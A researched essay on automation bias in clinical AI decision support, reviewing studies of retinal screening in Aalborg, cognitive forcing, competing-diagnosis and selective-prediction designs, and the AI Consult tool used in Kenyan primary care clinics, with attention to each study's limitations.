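Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and untreated damage can cause blindness. Denmark therefore offers people with diabetes regular screening. At Aalborg University Hospital, staff take a cross-sectional scan and five photographs of each retina. An eye specialist reviews the images within an hour while the patient waits.

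Since 2018 the hospital has used commercial software that looks for two signs of the disease: bleeding and microaneurysms, which are tiny bulges in the blood vessels. The doctor gets the ten original photographs, followed by ten processed copies on which the software outlines any suspicious spots. The software also labels each copy green, yellow or red, depending on how many spots it found.

Bach, Nørgaard and colleagues (2023), in *If I Had All the Time in the World*, interviewed seven of the hospital's ophthalmologists for about an hour each and watched three of them work for about four hours each. When the AI labeled all of a patient's photographs green, the doctors spent roughly 5 seconds on each instead of 15, saving about 100 seconds per patient over ten photographs. Healthy retinas are probably quicker to read anyway, so the labels may not explain the whole difference, but several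 doctors said all-green labels made them speed up. One said the colors did not matter "unless it's all green", though he wasn't sure what determined each color.

A green label means only that the software found neither of the two signs. One ophthalmologist recalled a large tumor in a photograph labeled green. The software was not designed to find tumors, but a doctor who looks at green photographs for a third of the usual time is less likely to notice one. Some of the doctors worried that the labels would falsely reassure opticians who use the same software, but they did not express that worry about themselves.

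### A screen without the AI's marks

Bach and colleagues then built a prototype that combined three strategies from research on bias. One is to hear the story first, which is the clinician-first order that Everett and colleagues tested. Another is to justify the decision by writing down the reasons for it. The third is to consider the opposite by looking at information that contradicts one's own conclusion.

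In the prototype, the doctor sees only the original photographs and enters an assessment in the patient's record. The next screen depends on what the doctor and the AI each found.

| Doctor's assessment | AI's assessment | Next screen |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | Abnormal | A box for the doctor's reasons, then the AI's marks |
| Abnormal | Normal | A box for the doctor's reasons, then a notice that the AI found nothing |
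| Normal | Abnormal | The AI's marks on the photograph |
| Normal | Normal | A banner saying that the AI found no microaneurysms or bleeding |

Doctors write their reasons before they see the AI's answer, so they can't adjust their reasons to fit the answer. If the doctor finds nothing and the AI finds something, the AI's marks prompt the doctor to consider the opposite conclusion. If neither finds anything, the banner gives doctors the reassurance they valued in the green labels, but is more precise because it names the two signs the software looked for.

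Doctors have to do the extra typing only when they find something wrong, which could make "normal" a more tempting answer at the end of a long day. The effect may be small, since doctors at the hospital already had to describe abnormal findings in the record.

### Why time was the main objection

The researchers walked six ophthalmologists through the four paths and asked for their reactions. Five of the six had taken part in the earlier interviews. Nobody diagnosed patients with the prototype, and the researchers did not measure accuracy, so the results cannot show whether any of the strategies would prevent mistakes.

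The doctors' opinions on hearing the story first depended on how they already worked. Two who used the colored labels as an overview objected to losing them. One said that having the AI's answer from the start let her "shortcut looking through all the images". The other four didn't mind, mostly because they ignored the software or already looked at the original photographs first. Hiding the labels would therefore add the most time for the doctors whose judgment the labels influenced most.

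Justifying the decision was the least popular strategy. All the doctors worried about the extra work, which seemed to repeat what they already wrote in the record. A few saw some value in it, such as documenting a disagreement with the AI or sharing their reasoning with colleagues.

The doctors responded best to considering the opposite. Four of the six thought it would help most in making sure they missed nothing, and one pointed out that doctors get tired. It also interrupts only when the AI has found something the doctor hasn't. Five of the doctors felt that the software would be checking their work, which three of them liked. The other two distrusted the software because it mistook harmless pigment for disease, and one compared the arrangement to a janitor lecturing an executive.

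Denmark had 383 ophthalmologists for nearly 700,000 patients in 2018, or about 1,800 patients each. The hospital had bought the software partly to save time. If hiding the labels added the full 100 seconds for each patient with healthy retinas, 36 such patients would take an extra hour. The delay could be shorter. Bach and colleagues note that the veterinary radiologists in Fogliato's experiment took about as long in either order. But those radiologists had many more findings to check for, so they may have had less chance to save time by relying on the AI.

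Three of the six ophthalmologists expected the prototype to make diagnoses more accurate. One of them said that with unlimited time it would be "the optimal way to do it". The other three could not imagine their diagnoses becoming more accurate. All six thought it could help train less experienced doctors.

Bach and colleagues suggest turning such measures on periodically. Hiding the software's labels for one patient in ten would add at most 10 seconds per healthy patient on average, and would show the hospital how its doctors read photographs without them. Doctors might still rush through the other nine, so the hospital would have to check whether they took more care with those patients too.

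### Where cognitive forcing comes from

Cognitive forcing began in medicine, with checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" that interrupt a doctor's quick judgment. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied the idea to AI advice. Because clinicians are hard to recruit, the researchers used 199 online workers and an everyday task. Participants looked at pictures of meals, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and replaced it with one that had a similar flavor but less carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

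Two ordinary designs showed the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. One of them also showed a confidence figure when the AI was unsure. Three forcing designs made people click a button to see the suggestion, answer before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds for it. Some participants worked without AI.

The table shows how people chose the ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
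|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

With the ordinary designs, wrong advice lowered accuracy from 49% to 8%. Forcing raised it to 27%, a large improvement, but people would still have done much better on those questions without AI.

Forcing did not noticeably change accuracy over all the questions. People in the forcing designs did better when the AI was wrong, so they must have done slightly worse when it was right. The averages imply that they were correct about 67% of the time when the AI was right, compared with 72% for people in the ordinary designs. Forcing seems to have made people less willing to accept advice in general, as well as better at resisting bad advice. There were no clear differences among the three forcing designs, so the experiment does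 not show that answering first works better than waiting.

Buçinca and colleagues also report that people liked the most effective designs least. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, at 2.95 on a five-point scale compared with 2.64. They trusted them only slightly less and were only slightly less eager to use them, and these last two differences could be due to chance. The claim rests mainly on a correlation between liking or trusting the system less and doing better when the AI was wrong. This correlation could also arise because people who notice an AI's mistakes come to like it less, whatever the design.

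The benefit may be smaller for people who do not enjoy mental effort. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy such effort and from 3% to 6% among the others, though the smaller rise could be chance. A fully correct answer had both the right ingredient to remove and the best replacement. Both groups clearly improved at choosing the ingredient to remove.

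It is uncertain whether any of this carries over to doctors. They know far more about their task than the online workers knew about carbohydrates, but they also face many more interruptions. *Who Does What?*, a paper on the roles people give to language models, cites studies in which cognitive forcing made automation bias worse, and also points to "alert fatigue" among physicians.

### Presenting competing diagnoses

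Some researchers have tried to make doctors think by giving them a choice instead of a delay. A "judicial" system presents evidence for opposing diagnoses, and the doctor decides between them as a judge would.

In *From Oracular to Judicial*, Cabitza, Famiglini and colleagues (2025) tested this with 16 spine surgeons and radiologists, who looked for broken vertebrae in 18 difficult X-rays. They recorded a diagnosis for each X-ray, then saw two maps of the image highlighting evidence for opposing diagnoses. Experienced clinicians became more accurate on complex cases, though the result was barely statistically significant. Less experienced clinicians benefited less, perhaps because comparing the maps was too demanding. Beginners had gained the most, by contrast, from the aneurysm program that Kim and colleagues studied.

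The experiment compared each clinician's second answer with their first, so some of the improvement may have come from looking again. Because it did not compare the two maps with an ordinary recommendation, it also cannot show that competing diagnoses reduce automation bias.

*Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI* (Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza, 2025) describes a study that makes this comparison. Medical students and clinicians diagnose five written cases with one recommendation per case, then five with two competing recommendations. Some participants get both diagnoses from one system, while others get them from two systems, each supporting a different diagnosis. The paper appeared before data collection had finished, so it reports no results. Because everyone gets the single recommendations first, practice or tiredness could explain any difference between the two sets of cases.

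Participants also rate how much the decisions felt like their own. This rating matters for professional responsibility, but it doesn't measure independent judgment, because a doctor can feel fully in charge while choosing between two diagnoses that the software selected, even if the patient has neither.

A judicial design also withholds useful information if the software's analysis gives good reason to prefer one diagnosis. Suppose the diagnosis it ranks first is right 90% of the time. A doctor who sees two equally persuasive arguments has to choose between them and will sometimes choose wrongly. Different doctors may also choose different sides, so the design could make diagnoses less consistent while protecting doctors' independence.

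Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tried a lighter measure in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 physicians trained to use AI six written cases, along with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 that they could consult. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations. One randomly assigned group also saw warnings about the AI's reliability, consisting of ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each recommendation, an accuracy rating and a traffic light. The researchers based these ratings on the average from three language models of different families.

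The group with the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning, with a margin of error from 1.4 to 13.9. The warnings were a nudge rather than cognitive forcing, because doctors could ignore the colors. A red light may have made physicians examine the case more carefully, or they may have trusted the light instead of ChatGPT. If they trusted the light, a green light on a wrong recommendation could reassure them, just as the green labels reassured the doctors in Aalborg.

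### An extra click for disagreeing

Cognitive forcing requires extra effort before a person can accept the AI's advice. SimClinician, a simulated system for diagnosing depression and post-traumatic stress disorder, instead requires extra effort to reject it. Accepting the AI's severity estimate takes one click, while overriding it takes an additional confirmation step. In simulations by Cenacchi and colleagues, this step raised acceptance by 22.9 percentage points.

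The study used a program in place of real psychologists. The researchers started with recordings of 276 clinical interviews and ran 10,000 simulated cases under each of 48 combinations of settings, for a total of 480,000. In each case, the program could accept the AI's estimate, raise it, lower it or defer the decision.

The published algorithm first gives each possible action a probability, based on the AI's predictions, some preset tendencies and a little random noise. It then draws an action at random. If the action is an override whose probability was below a set threshold, the algorithm changes it to an acceptance. The effect on acceptance is therefore a matter of arithmetic:

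chance of accepting with the rule = original chance of accepting + chance of every override below the threshold

Suppose a simulated psychologist has a 50% chance of accepting the estimate, a 30% chance of lowering it and a 20% chance of raising it. With a threshold of 25%, every decision to raise the estimate becomes an acceptance, so the acceptance rate rises from 50% to 70%. A threshold of 10% changes nothing, and with a threshold of 35% the simulated psychologist accepts every time.

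The rule can only increase acceptance, because it never changes an acceptance into an override. The researchers therefore built in the direction of the result, and its size depends on the threshold and probabilities they chose. Running 480,000 cases makes the figure of 22.9 a very precise description of the program, but not of how human psychologists would behave. They might click through the extra step without thinking, or abandon overrides they felt sure about.

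The preset tendencies mattered even more than the extra step. Simulated psychologists set to err on the side of safety accepted about 94% of the estimates, while those set to avoid escalating care accepted about 39%.

Acceptance is also a poor measure of safety here, because the step that chooses an action doesn't use the patient's correct diagnosis, so it treats an override that would fix the AI's mistake the same as one that would introduce a new mistake. Under two of the three sets of tendencies, the confirmation step reduced upward overrides, in which the psychologist rates a patient as more severely ill than the AI did, by 2 to 3 percentage points. Cenacchi and colleagues count this as a benefit because unnecessary escalation is costly, but the psychologist's higher rating may be right.

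The paper also concludes that the extra step adds almost no time, since 95% of the simulated decisions took less than about 139 milliseconds. But that figure measures only how fast the software runs. A psychologist could not read the evidence in that time, so the figure does not address the Danish eye specialists' objection.

There is some evidence that making people justify a disagreement changes what they do. Cenacchi and colleagues cite hospital prompts that reduced inappropriate prescribing by asking clinicians to give a reason for overriding a warning. Such prompts help when the warning is right, but they could also make clinicians follow a wrong one. Cenacchi and colleagues warn against mistaking gains in a simulation for clinical benefits, and recommend a small pilot to adjust the program to how clinicians actually behave. A larger trial could randomly assign psychologists to confirm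 their overrides, their acceptances or neither, using cases with known diagnoses. Researchers could then count how many of the extra acceptances were of wrong advice.

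## Hiding doubtful predictions: treating respiratory failure

Designs that make a doctor pause before seeing the AI's answer still show that answer, even when it is wrong. In selective prediction, the software withholds predictions that are likely to mislead and notifies the doctor, who then judges those cases without the AI's help. A 2023 experiment by Jabbour and colleagues found that explanations gave clinicians little protection from a biased model. They tested selective prediction in a preregistered experiment that they first posted in 2025.

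### The assumption that abstaining is neutral

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, describe a simple way to decide what to withhold. A model gives each case a score between 0 and 1, and the program defers to a person whenever the score falls in an uncertain middle range:

final answer = person's answer if lower limit ≤ score ≤ upper limit, and the model's answer otherwise

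Designers set the limits by trying many pairs on past cases. Among the pairs that don't send people too much work, they keep the one with the highest combined accuracy. This requires a person's answer to each past case, and designers have mostly used answers that people gave without AI. They therefore assume that someone who knows the AI has abstained will answer as if there were no AI.

Farzaneh, Ansari and colleagues (2023), in *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses*, simulated deferral in this way. They used 414 chest X-rays from patients who may have had acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure. The model alone was 84.7% accurate and physicians alone were 80.8% accurate. When physicians' answers replaced the model's on the 20.8% of images where it was uncertain, accuracy rose to 86.9%. The researchers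 acknowledge that the exercise was hypothetical. They used readings that physicians had already made without the AI, so no physician received a deferred image.

On the uncertain images, physicians were right 69.8% of the time and the model 59.6%. Deferring to physicians helps only because of this lead of about 10 points, so the benefit would shrink if physicians did worse after learning that the AI was unsure.

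### Three diagnoses that can occur together

As in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues used cases of acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs can no longer keep the blood's oxygen at a safe level. They again asked about pneumonia, heart failure (which can fill the lungs with fluid) and chronic lung disease. A patient can have any combination of these, or none. An infection may cause a weak heart to fail, for example, and the patient then needs treatment for both. The AI therefore scored each disease separately from 0 to 100, with 50 or more meaning the disease was likely. It could show its scores for pneumonia and chronic lung disease while withholding the one for heart failure.

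The cases came from 45 real patients. At least four physicians had reviewed each patient's record to establish which of the diseases had caused the respiratory failure. The 259 participants worked in hospitals in nine US states. About 70% were senior physicians, and most of the others were physician assistants or nurse practitioners. For each patient, the participants judged how likely each disease was and chose treatments. The correct treatments were antibiotics for pneumonia, intravenous diuretics (drugs that remove excess fluid) for heart failure, and steroids for chronic lung disease.

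Every clinician worked through three cases without AI, then six with it. In three of those six, the model got at least one prediction wrong. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every prediction and 134 to see a message that the model "defers to you" in place of the wrong ones. Clinicians in the second group also answered a question about what deferral meant. The correct answer was that a deferral did not show whether the tool had predicted the disease, and that they should make their own assessment.

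### Fewer false alarms but more missed treatments

The table covers only the diseases for which the model was mostly wrong, which account for 28 of its 135 predictions. Figures in parentheses are 95% confidence intervals.

| | No AI | Wrong prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 66% (56–75) | 56% (46–66) | 64% (54–73) |
| Disease present but not diagnosed | 39% (30–48) | 44% (35–54) | 46% (37–56) |
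| Disease absent but diagnosed | 27% (14–45) | 43% (26–62) | 21% (10–37) |
| Correct treatment decision | 62% (47–75) | 50% (36–65) | 55% (40–69) |
| Disease present but not treated | 31% (22–42) | 41% (31–53) | 42% (31–53) |
| Disease absent but treated | 40% (18–67) | 55% (28–79) | 41% (19–68) |

Each row comes from a separate statistical model, so the error rates and accuracy do not add up exactly. The models also account for differences between clinicians and between patients, so some changes are statistically clear even though the intervals overlap.

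Hiding the wrong predictions prevented most of the loss in diagnostic accuracy but less than half of the loss in treatment accuracy. The remaining seven-point gap in treatment accuracy could be due to chance, but the experiment can't rule out a real loss of that size.

The benefit of withholding wrong predictions came entirely from fewer false alarms. Clinicians who saw the wrong predictions treated more diseases that patients did not have, and withholding the predictions returned that rate to its level without AI. Diseases that patients did have went untreated as often when the AI withheld a wrong prediction as when it showed one, and clearly more often than without AI. Missed diagnoses also rose, from 39% to 46%, but this increase could be due to chance.

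For every 100 cases of these diseases, clinicians left 11 more untreated when the AI deferred than when they had no AI. A patient with pneumonia might get no antibiotics, for example, or a patient with heart failure might be left with lungs full of fluid. A colleague may notice the omission on the next round, but a patient already short of oxygen can deteriorate before then. Unnecessary treatment also does harm, since diuretics can dehydrate a patient and steroids raise blood sugar. A hospital would have to decide which error it can better tolerate, and the accuracy figure alone doesn't distinguish between them.

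Prior experience with decision support may have affected how clinicians responded to deferrals. Among the 78 clinicians who had used such software in practice, treatment accuracy was 61% both without AI (40–78) and when the AI deferred (40–79). Among those who had not, it fell from 64% (51–75) to 55% (42–67). Their rate of untreated disease rose from 30% to 43%, while the experienced group's rose from 35% to 37%. Experience may teach clinicians what a deferral means, but the researchers did not test the difference between the groups, and the intervals are wide. They also asked about decision support in general, so many of the experienced clinicians may never have used a program that defers.

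Withholding predictions helped physician assistants and nurse practitioners more than physicians. Physician assistants and nurse practitioners chose correctly 48% of the time when they saw wrong predictions and 61% when the AI withheld its prediction. For physicians, the figures were 52% and 54%.

If clinicians treat patients differently when they know the AI has abstained, simulations like Farzaneh's use the wrong human answers. If the message lowered the performance of the physicians in that simulation by the same seven points on deferred images, their lead over the model would fall from about 10 points to 3, and the gain from deferring would drop from about 2.1 percentage points to 0.7. The seven-point figure is uncertain and comes from a different task, but the example shows how much of a projected benefit can depend on assuming that clinicians answer the same way whether or not they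 know the AI has abstained.

### Why clinicians might miss more disease

Clinicians may read a deferral as a sign that the disease is absent. That would often have been wrong, because about half of the diseases with withheld predictions were present. The comprehension question about deferral makes a simple misunderstanding less likely, but a clinician can answer it correctly and still feel reassured by a missing prediction.

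The predictions that remain visible may also draw attention away from the missing one. A high score for pneumonia seems to explain why the patient is short of breath, so the clinician may stop looking for heart failure. Jabbour and colleagues suggest both explanations, but their experiment cannot separate them. Withholding all three predictions for some patients could do so. If clinicians still missed more disease with no other scores to distract them, the deferral message would be the more likely cause.

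The researchers also suggest that a deferral makes a case seem difficult, so clinicians switch to slower, more analytical thinking, which some research links to diagnostic errors. Clinicians did rate the cases as slightly harder, at 1.27 on a four-point scale compared with 1.17 without AI. But worse reasoning should increase both missed diagnoses and false alarms, and false alarms did not increase. The pattern looks more like a general reluctance to say that a disease is present.

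Fatigue is another possible explanation, because the three cases without AI always came first and no group worked through all nine without it. Tired clinicians might have considered fewer diagnoses and ordered fewer treatments in the later cases, whatever the screen showed. That would fit the similar rates of untreated disease in the two AI groups, 41% and 42%. Random assignment makes the comparison between those two groups fair, but the finding that abstention is not neutral depends on comparing later cases with earlier ones.

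### Choosing what to hide without knowing the answer

Jabbour and colleagues used the known diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold. This let them study how people respond to deferral without also testing whether a program can detect its own mistakes, but hospitals don't have the diagnoses in advance. Only about 10% of the withheld predictions were right, whereas Farzaneh's model was right on 59.6% of the images where its confidence was low. A real program would therefore withhold many correct predictions and still show the wrong ones made with high confidence.

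A model's confidence can also be a poor guide to which predictions to hide. In *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, Lechuga Lopez, Shamout and Rudner (2026) tested models that diagnose several conditions at once from intensive-care data. Withholding uncertain predictions could make performance substantially worse, even for models that did well on standard measures. This happened because the models were severely miscalibrated. Their stated confidence did not match how often they were right, and the mismatch varied by condition.

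Another approach is to train a second program, an auditor, to predict the first one's mistakes. Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, simulated this with emergency department records from two hospitals. They scored decisions on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When deciding whom to send home, clinicians at one hospital scored 0.905 alone, 0.814 when they saw every prediction, and 0.914 with the best auditor. At the other hospital, the best auditor removed most of the harm, but clinicians still scored slightly lower than they did alone (0.917 compared with 0.927).

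The auditors were less useful for identifying the sickest arrivals, a task at which the AI was better than the clinicians. At the first hospital, clinicians scored 0.772 alone, 0.796 when they saw every prediction and 0.784 with the best auditor. They scored lower with the auditor than with every prediction because it also hid useful advice.

These simulated clinicians could not make the mistake that Jabbour and colleagues found. The simulation's rules had them change a decision only when the AI predicted a worse outcome than they had, and keep their original decision whenever the auditor hid a prediction. They therefore could not miss more disease than clinicians working alone. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that they did not consider how users would interpret a missing alert.

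### Withholding silently or openly

A program could also hide a prediction without notifying the clinician. Clinicians using Jabbour's display would notice that a score was missing beside the other two, but they could easily miss a hidden prediction in software that shows an alert only when it detects a problem. If no alert appeared, the doctor couldn't tell whether the software had found no disease or had been unable to judge. A breast-screening program that labels a scan as normal at least gives the doctor an explicit result.

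Suppose a program checks 1,000 patients for heart failure. It raises an alert for 100, classifies 800 as clear, and makes no prediction for the other 100 because their cases are too uncertain. Heart failure is present in 40 of the 800 (5%) and 40 of the last 100 (40%). If the program displays nothing for either group, the doctor sees 900 patients without an alert, of whom 80, or about 9%, have the disease. If the program marked the uncertain cases, the doctor could pick out the 100 patients whose risk is 40%.

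Bondi and colleagues compared the two approaches directly, though not in medicine. They asked 198 members of the public whether photographs from wildlife cameras contained an animal. The model would defer on all 80 photographs. People were right 58.4% of the time when they saw no message about the AI and 61.9% when they read that it had deferred. The researchers think the message may have made people concentrate harder, but they caution that the result may not carry over to other tasks. In their experiment, people answered a single yes-or-no question about each photograph, so no other predictions on the screen could draw attention away from the missing one.

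The two approaches would probably affect trust differently. Silent withholding removes many of the AI's visible mistakes, so clinicians would come to think it more reliable than it is. That may do little harm while the filter works. But if the patient population changes and the filter starts letting errors through, clinicians will have had little practice at spotting them. Doctors who later learned that the software had been withholding uncertain predictions might also stop taking any reassurance from the absence of a prediction.

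When an AI openly withholds doubtful predictions, clinicians can see where it is weak, but this can also make them trust its remaining predictions more. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 455 people made eight financial decisions. One group knew that the AI would advise only when it judged its advice to be useful, and received no advice on two of the decisions. The other group received advice every time. On the last two decisions, where everyone received advice, people who considered themselves financially expert accepted it 53% of the time if the AI had sometimes withheld advice and 38% if it had not. The other participants accepted it 68% and 73% of the time, respectively, a difference that could be due to chance.

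The AI in that experiment abstained at random and all its advice was sound, so the abstentions did not improve the advice. The self-described experts still became more receptive to it. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this mainly to the experts having fewer recommendations to weigh against their own opinions. Senior doctors might respond in the same way, which would help if the remaining predictions were good but do harm if the filter had missed the bad ones.

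Jabbour's experiment gives little sign of such a change among clinicians. Whether or not the AI sometimes abstained, it showed clinicians a set of predictions that were right 91% of the time. On those cases, clinicians made the correct treatment decision 76% of the time without AI, 81% with an AI that never abstained, and 83% with one that sometimes did. Clinicians who knew that the AI held back some of its predictions still did not follow the rest closely enough to match its accuracy.

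## An AI that speaks when it sees an error: clinics in Kenya

At Penda Health, a private network of 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, software called AI Consult uses a language model to check each patient's record while the clinician is writing it. It comments on the clinician's notes instead of opening with its own diagnosis, and interrupts only for what it classifies as a serious problem. The critiquing programs of the 1980s worked in much the same way, but each covered one field, such as anesthesia, while a language model can comment on almost any illness.

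Penda needs that breadth. Its clinics handle more than 1,000 visits a day, and most patients see a clinical officer, who diagnoses and prescribes without a doctor after three years of training and a supervised internship. Penda's earlier attempts to support these officers included decision trees built into the electronic record, according to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025). The trees helped raise adherence to national guidelines from 40% to over 90% within a year, but they covered only some common conditions.

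### Advice on request

To use the first version of AI Consult, introduced in February 2024, an officer had to click a button and choose a type of feedback. In *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) found that officers went from using it in 4% of visits to 47% over eight months. Korom and colleagues reported that use eventually reached about 60%.

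In interviews, some officers said they asked for advice only when a case was complex or unclear, so they might not ask about one that looked familiar. Suppose an officer makes mistakes in 10 of 100 cases and asks for advice only about the 30 that seem unclear. If only 5 of the 10 mistakes are among those 30, even a perfect adviser can catch only half the mistakes. Obong’o and colleagues therefore recommend looking for alternatives to advice on request, although they did not check whether the visits without advice contained more errors.

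Officers also did not always use the advice they asked for. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 visits in which officers had requested the longest form of feedback. The officers left their notes unchanged in 62% of these visits. Yet 99.5% of officers' ratings of the software's responses during the first eight months were positive.

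The reviewers found safety concerns in 547 of the original notes, and the AI's advice reduced or removed a risk in 118 visits. They also found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 of the AI's responses, and 67 of these were at least partly reflected in the final notes. Officers seem to have adopted harmful advice more readily than useful advice, but this comparison may overstate the AI's influence because 37 of the harmful responses omitted an important diagnosis. If the officer had not thought of the diagnosis either, it would be missing from the final notes even if the officer had ignored the AI. Follow-up reviews found no patients who had been harmed.

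### Checking in the background

The second version, introduced in January 2025, requires no click. Whenever an officer finishes typing in an important field, such as the patient's history, the diagnosis or the medications, the record system sends the notes so far to GPT-4o. The model returns one of three colors with its reasons and a suggested action. Green appears as a check mark, and yellow as a bell that the officer can open or ignore. Red opens a window that the officer must acknowledge before continuing, but the officer doesn't have to change anything.

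OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) describes an officer who had diagnosed bacterial tonsillitis in a patient whose blood test also showed low hemoglobin and unusually small red blood cells. AI Consult flagged that the diagnosis did not explain these results, and the officer added iron-deficiency anemia. In another case, reported in NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, an officer received a yellow alert to check the heart of a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. The alert prompted her to examine him again, but she found the murmur herself, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect.

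This design combines elements of the clinician-first and AI-first workflows. The officer fills in each field before the software comments on it, but a comment on the history can appear before the officer has written a diagnosis. By the time the officer chooses a treatment, the software may have commented on every earlier field.

### When to interrupt, and about what

Penda first considered running the check when the officer sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, officers had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take it back. Checking much earlier would have flagged notes only because they were unfinished. Penda decided to run the check when the officer leaves a field. But acknowledging a red alert about one field counted as leaving the field the officer was now working on, so the software checked that half-written text and sometimes produced another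 red alert.

As more officers used the software at once, its responses slowed until they no longer arrived in time, and engineers had to rebuild parts of it to bring the average response time below three seconds. Penda also preferred GPT-4o for its speed over slower models that might have handled difficult questions better. Some officers were used to writing their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine, when even an instant response would come too late. Penda coached them to write during the visit instead.

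Setting the thresholds for alerts was just as difficult. Penda does this by describing each color to the model and giving it examples. Missing vital signs, such as pulse and temperature, trigger a red alert because the officer needs them to choose tests and make a diagnosis. In early testing, gaps in the patient's history also triggered red alerts. These alerts were reasonable, but resolving them all would have required officers to write far more than they normally did, so Penda relaxed the rule. It also had to stop the software from flagging missing blood pressure readings for children, which its clinics do not routinely take. If officers see too many alerts like these, they may start closing every alert unread.

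An early design showed nothing when the model found no problem, so officers waited in case an alert was still coming. Penda added the green check mark to show that the check was complete.

### Fewer errors in the notes

Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits between January and April 2025, when Penda gave the second version to a randomly chosen half of its officers. Physicians who did not know which officers had the software rated the notes from 5,666 of the visits. From March onward, officers with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that treatment errors occurred in about 49% of visits with AI Consult and 57% without it. Physicians who rated the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error, so the absolute rates are less certain than the difference between the groups.

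The study measured the combined effect of the software and pressure from management to act on it. In February, visits ended with an unresolved red alert about as often in the AI group as in the other group. Penda could compare them because it also ran the checks for officers without AI Consult, but didn't show them the results. It then began coaching the officers in the AI group and sent each one their rate of unresolved red alerts and their rank among colleagues. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed near 40% in the other. The AI group made only 4% fewer treatment errors than the other group in February, a difference small enough to be due to chance, and 13% fewer after the coaching began. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

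A green check mark also did not reliably mean that the treatment was right. Physicians found treatment errors in 34% of the visits where the software's last verdict on treatment was green, compared with 68% where it was red. Part of the reason may be that AI Consult reads the officer's diagnosis along with the rest of the notes. Doctors' mistakes easily misled GPT-4o in the experiments by Lopez and colleagues, so the model may approve an officer's mistake because the mistake is already in the notes.

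### Learning, or writing for the checker

At the start of the study, the software's first check produced at least one red alert in 45% of the AI group's visits. By the end, that share had fallen to 35%. Among officers who could not see the alerts, it stayed between 45% and 50%. Korom and colleagues conclude that officers in the AI group had learned to avoid common mistakes before the software pointed them out.

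The officers might instead have learned what to write to avoid a red alert. The software checks only the record, so an officer who knows that a missing pulse triggers a red alert can prevent it by measuring the child's pulse or by typing a plausible number. Penda's rankings gave officers a reason to care about the color itself. The measured improvements were also larger when language models graded the same kind of notes than when physicians did. With GPT-4.1 as the grader, for example, the estimated reduction in treatment errors was 21.5%. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that this may be an instance of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people aim for it.

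Writing for the checker is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because physicians also found fewer errors. First alerts about treatment also became less common, by 10 to 15 percentage points, and clinicians usually have to prescribe something different to avoid those. Longer notes do not explain the change, because the typical note grew almost as much in the other group (from 400 to 490 characters) as in the AI group (from 500 to 600) over the study.

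A better test would switch the alerts off for some experienced users and have a second clinician examine the same patients. If the officers had learned, their decisions would remain better without the alerts. The test would also show whether months of assistance had instead weakened their skills, as may have happened to the Polish colonoscopy doctors.

Under either explanation, an officer's first answer may not be fully independent of the software. Officers write the first draft before receiving any comment on that patient, but by then they have received hundreds of comments on earlier patients. If the draft already reflects those comments, counting how often officers change it after an alert will understate the software's influence.

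### A trial that followed the patients

Korom and colleagues found no clear difference in how patients felt afterward. When called eight days after the visit, 3.8% of the AI group's patients and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, but only about 39% of patients answered the call.

A randomized trial then tested more carefully whether AI Consult affected patients. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 of their patients. Researchers phoned the patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. The main outcome was treatment failure, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned higher-level care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis or death. A panel of Kenyan family physicians judged each reported event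 without knowing which group the officer was in.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the other group, an unadjusted odds ratio of 1.08. Adjusting for differences between clinics and officers lowered the odds ratio to 0.77 (95% interval 0.55 to 1.08), which changed the result from slightly worse with AI to apparently better.

The likely reason is that the two groups' patients were spread differently across the clinics. The AI group saw more patients than the other group at the Zimmerman clinic (1,088 compared with 401) and fewer at the Pipeline clinic (90 compared with 585). If failures were more common at the clinics where the AI group did more of its work, its total could be higher even if the software helped. The table shows how this could happen with two invented clinics.

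| | Failures without AI | Failures with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 40 of 4,000 (1.0%) | 16 of 2,000 (0.8%) |
| Clinic B | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) |
| Both clinics | 80 of 5,000 (1.6%) | 106 of 5,000 (2.1%) |

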